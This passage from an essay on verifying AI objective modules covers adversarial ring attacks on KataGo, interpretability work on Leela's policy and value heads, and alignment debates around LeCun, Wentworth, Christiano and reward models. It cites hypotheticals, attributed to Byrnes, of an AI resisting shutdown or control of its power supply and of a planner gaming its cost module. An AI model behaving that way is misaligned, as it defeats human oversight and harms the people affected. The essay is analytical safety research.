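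But missing examples cannot fully explain these errors. In tic-tac-toe, starting games from random positions removed almost all the large errors, but it also let the program visit every position many times. Go has far too many positions for that, so a network has to apply what it learns from some rings to others. The defended versions of KataGo trained on many rings and still misjudged new ones that differed in size, location or the shape of the stones inside. Human players consider these differences minor, and a player who can defend against one such ring can defend against the others.

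Tseng and colleagues conclude that the common cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. Their experiments cannot separate the two, because every program they tested learned mainly through self-play. A clearer test would be to train a strong Go program with the same network design against a varied population of opponents, and then train new adversaries against that program.

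## When the policy head and the value head disagree

KataGo kept losing to the ring attack because its value head evaluated the ring incorrectly. In other positions, the value head evaluates the best move correctly, but the policy head gives that move a low prior probability. The engine can then miss the move unless the search runs long enough for the value estimates to outweigh the prior.

A program can also choose moves without search by running the network once and playing the policy head's most probable move, so the value head does not affect the choice. Leela Chess Zero is strong even when it plays this way. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess for one of its networks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives a newer and larger Leela network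 a rating of 2,374 among chess engines, which is not comparable with a Lichess rating. That network also solved 93.9% of 100,000 chess puzzles.

The policy head therefore encodes preferences, in the sense that its probabilities rank the legal moves and a program can act on that ranking. It is trained on the visit counts of earlier searches, so the moves those searches visited more often usually rank higher.

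### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might rely on rules of thumb about the current position, or it might work out later moves. Jenner and colleagues tested which it does on 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the first position and outputs only the first move. If it works out the rook move, its information about h4 should affect the probability it gives to the knight move.

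This network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change the activations for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, the method that Du applied to ladders in Go. They made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for instance by removing a piece, and chose alterations that changed the strong network's answer but hardly affected the weaker one's. Then they ran the strong network on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy.

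They measured the effect in *log odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the squares in each puzzle that were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% to 37%.

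Jenner and colleagues next looked for how this information reaches the first move. A transformer moves information between squares through *attention heads*. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much information each square receives from every other. *Ablation* means setting part of a network to zero to see what depends on it. In a head called L12H12, they ablated the single weight that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Ablating the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

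Another 78 attention heads have weights that resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The network apparently uses these heads to compute which moves the piece could make from its new square.

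Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It is *bilinear*, which means that it scores pairs of squares:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

Here h₁ is the list of activations at the first move's target square, h_y is the list at a candidate square y, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

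The probe shows that the network encodes the third move, and the two interventions show that the choice of the first move depends on it. These results are for difficult puzzles that the network solves, and they are weaker when the opponent's reply does not land on the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

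Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that a chess network weighs alternative lines of play against each other. In 609 puzzles, the network was split about evenly between two first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as it should if the network is comparing them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could barely detect the seventh. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

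Lin and colleagues again found look-ahead in the newer Leela network, this time by tracing features instead of patching squares. They compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The average overlap corresponds to about 13 shared features, so the network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel.

Some lookahead therefore happens inside the learned network, before the explicit search begins. This supports a commenter's suggestion to Byrnes that a network trained on the outcomes of searches might learn to do some searching itself. The value head uses the same layers as the policy head, so it may benefit too, but these experiments measured only the choice of move.

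### Solutions lost before the output

The policy head may not choose the right move even when the network has computed it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They read its policy at every layer with a method called the *logit lens*. The method keeps the calculations up to a chosen layer, sets the contributions of all later layers to zero, and applies the policy head to the result, which gives a full list of move probabilities for that layer.

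These early policies play recognisable chess. In a tournament between them, their ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the next-to-last and 2,268 after the last. But in many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the solution first and the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*.

They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using nearly the same filters that gave them 23,601 solved ones. They kept only puzzles where, once the first move has been played, the full network gives each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50%. In an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the network failed on about 1,140, and the published percentages imply that it had forgotten roughly 450 of these.

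Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzle solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the solution was still the top move just before the last step of the last layer.

A middle layer might have picked the right move by luck or from a simple heuristic, such as giving check. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The bilinear probe was up to 79% accurate, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles.

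They also tested whether the middle layers' answers depended on looking ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the next-to-last layer ranked the right move first. Ablating the single weight in L12H12 made the move lose first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for ablating all the head's other weights. Information can take other routes, so 29.9% is a lower bound on how often the answer depended on look-ahead. The result still doesn't show that look-ahead produced every forgotten solution.

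### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. To measure this, they calculated how much each layer's policy would change a concept on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

For each layer, Δc is the average change in c across the possible moves, weighted by π(m), the probability that the layer gives to move m. The quantity c is one of Stockfish 8's scores, such as king safety. If a layer gives a sacrifice 60% and a quiet move 40%, and these moves change the king safety score by −50 and +20 hundredths of a pawn, then Δc is 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 20 = −22. Across 10,000 positions from engine games, the late layers progressively shifted probability towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and away from moves that create threats.

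To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers *steered* the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They calculated which direction in the next-to-last layer most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed every square's activations the opposite way by half their typical length. They chose this setting using the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting.

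Random directions helped much less, so disturbing the network doesn't fully explain the effect. But 71.7% probably overestimates how many puzzles the network forgot because of caution. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution to forget. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so steering towards aggression can produce the right answer without recovering a forgotten one.

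A simple bias toward captures and checks could also produce part of the effect. Sandmann and colleagues found that steering worked somewhat better with concepts more closely tied to such moves, but three of the four safety concepts still worked clearly better than this link predicted. Another result supports the explanation more directly. When the researchers steered in an early layer, about three quarters of the improvement on the recovered puzzles appeared only in the last layer, where the solution would otherwise have been lost.

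The missed mate in one that Lin and colleagues traced to a white pawn was a similar mistake. But the caution is useful in most positions. Although the last layer discards these solutions, it also adds about 600 rating points. The next-to-last layer's top move is right on only 76.7% of the solved puzzles.

Miłosz and colleagues saw a comparable trade-off when they trained the newer network further on puzzle solutions alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating without search fell by 258 points. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between puzzle positions and the positions that arise in the network's own games. The result shows that a policy can get better at finding sacrifices while getting worse at chess overall, though it does not isolate the effect of caution.

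### What the value head outputs in these puzzles

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head ranks highest. This disagreement is between the two heads, whereas Grupen and colleagues had measured disagreement between the value head and the search's visit counts in small games.

The two heads agree much more closely on the puzzle position before anyone moves. The table gives the value head's average output for the player who must find the solution.

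| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw, before the move | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss, before the move | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

Before the move, the value head gives the forgotten puzzles an average value of −0.15 on AlphaZero's scale, so it rates a winning player as slightly worse off. One ply later, it usually evaluates the position as winning for that player.

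Sandmann and colleagues explain the low first estimate with a consistency check. If a player picked moves according to the policy head's probabilities, the chance of winning would be the average of the chances after each move, weighted by the move's probability. This average is 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%. The correct move has an average probability of only 16.9%, so it adds 12.8 percentage points to the total even though it usually wins.

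The value head's output before the move is thus a reasonable forecast for a player who follows the policy head without searching. However, the value head is trained to predict the results of games in which a search picks the moves. A search of the usual length nearly always finds these solutions, so 21.6% is much too low a forecast for those games.

### What search repairs, and at what cost

The policy head learns from visit counts, so its mistakes might come from the search. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with its original training settings. The searches stopped after a median of 861 visits. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The next-to-last layer's policy would have had a lower training loss than the final layer's in 77.5% of the puzzles.

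Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy head towards the solution. The researchers think that the positions most likely never occurred in training, and that the network applied caution it had learned from other positions.

They then ran the engine with its normal playing settings and different limits on the number of *nodes*, or positions searched. With one node, the engine plays the policy head's top move. In a second version, they replaced the final policy with the one from the next-to-last layer but left the value head unchanged. The table shows how often each version played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles.

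| Nodes | Final policy | Next-to-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search repairs most of the damage quickly. At AlphaZero's speed in its match against Stockfish, searching 2,048 nodes would take about a fortieth of a second. But the last layer still makes more search necessary. With 32 nodes, the final policy finds about as many solutions as the next-to-last layer's policy finds with eight.

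The formula from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* gives a similar ratio. With two moves, A and the better move B, B catches up in visits when its lead in average value reaches 2λ(P_A − P_B), where P_A and P_B are the moves' priors. The median probability of the correct move in these puzzles is 0.159 in the final policy and 0.262 in the policy from the next-to-last layer. If there is only one other move, the correct move leads by 0.3 in average value, and c is 1, the correct move catches up after about 16 visits with the final policy and about 5 with the earlier one.

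### An audit of the value head alone

Suppose an auditor examines only Leela's value head to find out whether the engine will play winning sacrifices. For each forgotten puzzle, the auditor compares the value head's output after the sacrifice with its output after the quiet alternative. The value head rates the sacrifice higher in 97.0% of the puzzles. But the engine plays the wrong move in all the puzzles when it searches one node, and in 46.3% of them when it searches eight.

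The puzzles were selected because the policy head fails on them, so these error rates do not apply to ordinary games. The errors do show that the engine can play wrong moves even when its value head is correct, because the moves come partly from the policy head. An auditor who looked only at the policy head would wrongly predict failure in every puzzle, although the engine solves 99.1% of them with 2,048 nodes.

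A defender of the value-head audit can reply that nobody runs a serious engine with eight nodes, and that with enough search the value head's estimates outweigh the policy head's priors. The mathematics supports the second point, since the priors lose weight as the search grows, and so do the results at 800 nodes and above. For a player who always searches that much, the policy head's cautious priors make little difference to the choice between moves like these.

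Search can correct the policy head partly because the rules of chess let Leela score a checkmate exactly. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, about half of those within three plies. When the correction depends on the value head, it fails if the value head is wrong. The self-play search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, mostly because the value head rated the position after the correct move as lost.

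Forgotten puzzles are also fairly easy to repair, because the policy head gives the correct move a substantial probability. Miłosz and colleagues found that when the newer network chose the wrong move, it ranked the correct one second 71% of the time. A search of ordinary length may never try a move with a far lower probability, as in the earlier example of an immediate win with a tiny prior. Leela's self-play settings avoid this at the root by treating every unvisited move as a certain win, but its normal playing settings do not.

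MuZero might need more search than Leela to correct the same error, because its learned model tends to be less accurate after moves with low priors, as He and colleagues found. Even a correct value head might then evaluate the wrong position.

Even in Leela, a search with many nodes at the root gives most positions deeper in the tree only a few visits. Leela's default settings use the same selection constants there as at the root. If a forgotten puzzle arises four plies into a line and gets eight visits, the table suggests that the search will miss the solution almost half the time and may back up too low a value for the whole line. More search would correct the error at that position, but it would also add new positions at the edge of the tree, where the policy head again determines what the search examines first.

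## Whether locating the value head is enough to verify the system

In the forgotten puzzles, an auditor could find Leela's value head, read its output correctly and still predict the wrong move. Finding the objective module is therefore only one step in verifying a system. The auditor also has to show that the module governs what the system does, work out what it scores highly and by how much, and bound how badly it can misjudge untested states.

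| Step | AlphaZero and similar programs | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Find the module | Yes: the value head, plus the rules at the end of a game | Yes: the value head, plus the predicted rewards in Atari |
| Show that it governs behaviour | Mostly, if the search is long enough | Less clearly, because a learned model supplies the states it scores |
| Read its criteria | Partly | Decoders show boards, not what makes them score well |
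| Limit its errors on untested states | Only in games small enough to check completely | No |

Engineers chose where the value head would be when they designed the programs. Its output also mostly determines play in long searches, although in short ones the policy head's bias toward cautious moves often overrides it. The criteria the value head uses to evaluate positions are much less clear. McGrath and colleagues recovered sensible piece values but did not show how much of the value head's output those values explain. Even a full list of criteria would not show whether a bonus for a knight on f5 reflected a goal or an inaccurate forecast of the game's result.

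The programs clearly fail the last step. KataGo's estimated win probability was above 99% in ring positions that it had already lost. Grupen and colleagues could check every position in tic-tac-toe, and the worst errors were close to the largest possible.

A useful limit would be a number ε such that

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε

for every state s that the search can reach, where v is the value head's output and V is the true value. If ε were 0.1, the value head would correctly order any two positions whose true values differed by more than 0.2. Averaging many outputs could not push the error above 0.1 either.

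Testing a sample of positions gives a much weaker assurance. If an auditor tests 30,000 random positions and finds no error above 1, the auditor can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 positions of the same kind. But AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish, so an error rate just under that limit would still mean about eight badly misjudged positions a second. The search also visits more unusual positions than the sample contains.

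### What a known location makes possible

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI systems with separate parts for modelling the world and judging outcomes. In the comments on his 2023 post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that this separation matters even if each part consists of a trillion unreadable numbers, because engineers still know where each part is, what role it plays and how training updates it. They can therefore consider interventions that would make no sense in an undivided network.

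An auditor can have the value head score a million positions without playing any games. Computers have solved every chess endgame with seven or fewer pieces, so the auditor can measure the value head's error on those positions by comparing its scores with the true results. Low error would be only weak evidence that the value head is accurate in crowded middlegames, but high error would be enough to show that it is unreliable.

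Engineers can also replace the module. For instance, reversing the sign of the value head's output would directly test whether the head controls AlphaZero's play. Retraining is also possible, and it helped KataGo against known ring attacks but not new ones.

One commenter on Byrnes's post warned against relying on the labels, because the part that proposes actions and the part that judges them probably each learn some of the other's job, and the first may end up maximising something other than the second's output. Byrnes answered that he could rename the parts "function #5829" and "function #6241" and still explain step by step how such a system becomes dangerous. That is a fair defence of the terminology, but the problem the commenter described occurred in Leela, where the policy head gave more probability to quiet moves that the value head rated below the sacrifice.

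### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes changing an AI's objective by finding its internal concept for what people want it to pursue, finding its search process, and rewiring the search to pursue that concept. He calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search".

Wentworth assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search that can work towards many different targets. He also assumes that the AI has a usable internal concept of the desired target, such as human values, the user's intentions or a willingness to accept correction. If both assumptions hold, he argues, retargeting removes the *inner alignment* problem, which is that a trained system may pursue a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. It leaves the *outer alignment* problem of choosing the right objective.

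AlphaZero meets most of the first assumption by design, since its search is code that accepts values from any source. Its network makes the second assumption harder to meet. Suppose an engineer wants AlphaZero to pursue king safety and replaces the value head with a probe for that concept. If the probe actually responds to the number of pieces near the king, as in the earlier example, the search will crowd pieces around the king whether or not they protect it.

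Wentworth expects that engineers would have to write the target in the AI's internal language instead of finding it ready-made. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". Engineers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before the AI became capable enough to pursue a bad objective. He does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous and the target might lose its meaning as the AI's concepts changed.

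In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the assumption about search. He argued that a system limited to 10^15 calculations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then much of the intelligence lies in how it generates them. Changing the criterion for choosing a plan would not change how the system generates plans.

Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own heuristics for a new goal. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps the search decide where to look first, and this works for any exit. He also pointed out that people take on unfamiliar jobs all the time, so they must have some search process that accepts new goals. Shah came to accept that a trained system could work this way, but still expected its skills to be tuned to its training tasks.

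AlphaZero fits Shah's expectation better. Another commenter considered retargeting Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it has at any point in the game, and noted that Stockfish's shortcuts for judging who is winning would be useless. AlphaZero would have the same problem with its policy head, which is trained to suggest winning moves. A move that saves every pawn but loses the game might have such a low prior that the search never tries it.

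Pursuing the new target also requires predicting future pawn counts. AlphaZero could count pawns at the leaves of its search, but those are only a few plies away, so a plan that loses five pawns later in the game would look harmless. To plan further ahead, it would have to learn these predictions through new self-play. Engineers could easily set this up by changing the reward, but that would produce another value head with unknown contents. Retargeting AlphaZero therefore removes the inner alignment problem only where the search can reach outcomes that the new target scores directly.

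### Choosing the highest score

The king-safety probe shows a general problem with searching by an imperfect score. Suppose a readable formula predicts the value head's output with an r² of 0.75, the accuracy that probes reached for Stockfish's total score, leaving a quarter of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part averages zero over all positions, but the search favors positions with high outputs, and those tend to be high partly for unexplained reasons. If both parts follow bell curves and a position is rated 0.8 above average, then on average 0.6 of that comes from the formula and 0.2 from the unexplained part.

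Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring plan from a random set. For 99% of plans the score is exactly right, with true values spread evenly between −0.8 and +0.8. The other 1% score +0.9 but lead to certain defeat, so their true value is −1. This score looks excellent in an ordinary test, with an average error of 0.019 and an r² of 0.84.

| Options compared | Chance of picking a misjudged plan | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
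|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.86 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.90 | −1.00 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten plans gives much better results than taking one at random. With a hundred plans, the true value of the chosen plan is negative, and with a thousand the program almost always picks a disastrous one. The chosen plan's score rises each time, so someone who watched only the scores would think the results were steadily improving.

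AlphaZero's search is less vulnerable than this, because further simulations and self-play games often expose an overrated line. The errors that remain are mostly ones that neither exposes, such as KataGo's overrating of its ring-shaped groups. In that case, the adversary selected the errors by training until it found positions that KataGo's value head badly misjudged.

### LeCun's separate cost module

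Yann LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes building future AI systems with a known objective module. He still advocates this plan as executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. Most of its parts have rough counterparts in AlphaZero and MuZero.

| LeCun's design | What it does | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic cost | Gives each state a fixed score for "discomfort" | The game's rules, which score the result |
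| Trainable critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | The value head |
| World model | Predicts what an action will lead to | The rules in AlphaZero, the dynamics function in MuZero |
| Planner | Searches for actions with a low total cost | Monte Carlo tree search |

The passages that Byrnes quotes from the paper describe the intrinsic cost as hard-wired and impossible to train, to stop the system's behaviour from drifting. It might include pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human company and discomfort at human suffering. In the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, divides the objective into a task and a set of *guardrails* that implement safety constraints. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

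C = T(sₙ) + Σ G(sₜ)

where T is the task cost of the final predicted state, G is the guardrail cost, and the sum runs over all the predicted states.

Suppose a robot is clearing a table. Reaching past a person while holding a knife has a guardrail cost of 5, and leaving the knife where it is has a task cost of 8. The lowest-cost plan is to reach past the person. Engineers could fix this by raising the guardrail cost to 100 or by forbidding such plans. But either fix works only if the world model predicts that a person will be there. LeCun wants world models to leave out irrelevant and unpredictable details, so a guardrail depends on the model keeping the details that matter for safety.

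Byrnes agrees that this kind of system might be safe, but argues that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost module. Pain, hunger and curiosity are risky drives. For example, an AI that wants to avoid a flat battery has a reason to stop people from controlling its power supply. Removing those three drives would not be enough, he says, because almost any strong goal gives a system similar reasons to gain resources and resist being switched off.

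The friendly drives are difficult for a different reason. The paper describes them only briefly, so Byrnes guesses at how engineers might build one. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy or someone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of these ratings, then freeze the network inside the cost module. An AI that strapped people into beds and gave them endless heroin might score very well, since the people would be cheerful, close by and full of praise.

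Two learned functions can fail in this design. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict those scores for plans unlike any that the AI has tried. Byrnes argues that the AI's own planning makes both problems worse because it searches for states with unusually high scores. In his example, an AI whose frozen network gives high scores to films of happy people starts making its own films and finds that certain strange textures score even higher. AlphaZero has only the second problem, because the rules of chess score every finished game correctly.

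A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's latent states, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the frozen module's task easier. But if further training changed the latent state that represents "a person is in pain", the frozen module would still respond to the old state.

Another participant in the discussion proposed slowing the world model's learning so that the cost module, the critic and the people overseeing the system could keep up. Their follow-up post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests further changes to LeCun's architecture. Slower learning would help with changing coordinates, but the planner could still find plans that an unchanged network misjudges.

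LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly, and the forum post *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* complains that he has ignored such criticism. The post also quotes LeCun calling the intrinsic cost "an unknown function", and treats this as an admission that nobody can write one. That seems to be a misreading, because the quoted sentence is about ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies the reward. In LeCun's own design, engineers write the intrinsic cost.

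His public statements do outline a reply. In a 2025 LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he proposes to hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considers empathy and submission to humans essential, and would add many simple rules. One of his examples, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, is not to swing an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

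Hardwiring would prevent the objective from changing, but Byrnes questions whether it is right to begin with. The simple rules are the more convincing part of LeCun's reply, because engineers can test whether a robot keeps its arm still near people. Empathy and submission are much harder to code, and Byrnes's objection applies fully to them.

LeCun also expects engineers to correct mistakes as they appear. In his slides, he recommends using reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result, to adjust the world model or the critic. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he describes how game programs correct their value functions in a similar way. A chess program can learn from millions of defeats without harm, but outside games the correction might come too late if the first serious error did lasting damage.

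How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves. A commenter on *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, which records an exchange between LeCun and the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, summarises LeCun as thinking that the problem looks manageable in various ways and that people can reconsider if the outlook worsens. LeCun called a sudden leap in AI capabilities "utterly impossible", but the commenter thought that even a leap lasting only months had more than a 10% chance. With slow progress, people would have more chances to find errors in a cost module while the system was still weak enough to correct.

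### Starting from an aligned policy

In the 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests a way to avoid having to read a powerful system's objective. The post uses AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which the network learns to imitate its own searches, as a model for improving other systems. If the first policy were aligned with what people want, and every round of training preserved that alignment, the final policy would be aligned too.

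Christiano does not think tree search itself would preserve alignment if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. He has in mind gentler improvements, such as letting a system think for longer. An AI asked to review a contract could split the task into questions about each clause, answer them separately and combine the answers. Training would then teach it to give the combined answer directly. Christiano hopes this process could make a policy that in some sense "wants" to be aligned both smarter and more aligned.

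This makes verification a step-by-step proof, in which small chances of failure compound. If each round independently had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through a hundred rounds would be only 37%. In another 2017 post, which a commenter quotes, Christiano put the basic strategy's chance of success at "perhaps as high as 50%" for training harmless agents of one advanced type.

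A commenter objected that imitating the stronger policy is itself unsafe, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee what the network learns. Leela's forgotten puzzles are a small example, and KataGo's mistakes with rings suggest that the training loop can also converge on an error that both sides share.

Another commenter noted that games keep the loop tied to reality, because someone eventually wins even if both players choose random moves. A system that thinks for longer about a contract gets no such result. Someone who replied accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect than Christiano's method in general.

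### Reading the reward models behind language models

Developers of language models already use learned objective modules whose location they know. A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It learns from human judgements about which responses are better, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. LeCun also mentions systems in which a language model generates many candidates and a separate network selects the best one, as in the table of random plans.

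In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Brian Christian, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten openly available reward models. They scored every possible one-token response, rather than a sample of responses (a token is a word or piece of a word). The prompts asked, for example, for the greatest or worst thing ever in one word. Models built for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently, overvalued common tokens, and changed their rankings when the question was reworded. Some also showed biases against particular groups.

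Grupen and colleagues checked every state in tic-tac-toe, so none went untested. Checking a reward model on every possible response is feasible only when the responses are very short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible responses of two tokens and 10^50 of ten. A reward model normally scores responses hundreds of tokens long, so researchers again have to rely on samples or on understanding the network.

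*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) traces some of these preferences to the language models that developers used to build the reward models. Reward models based on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement and freedom, while those based on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about connection, such as love and friendship. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on the same human judgements with the same method. An auditor who inspected only those judgements would therefore miss some of the reward model's preferences.

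These studies can show that two reward models disagree, or that one is inconsistent, but usually not which is right. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so Wang and colleagues could prove KataGo wrong. Researchers can judge computer programs and mathematical proofs almost as conclusively, because a computer can run the programs and check the proofs. For advice, essays or a conversation with someone in distress, a researcher can only ask more people, who may disagree with one another or favour the same flattering answer as the people whose judgements trained the model.
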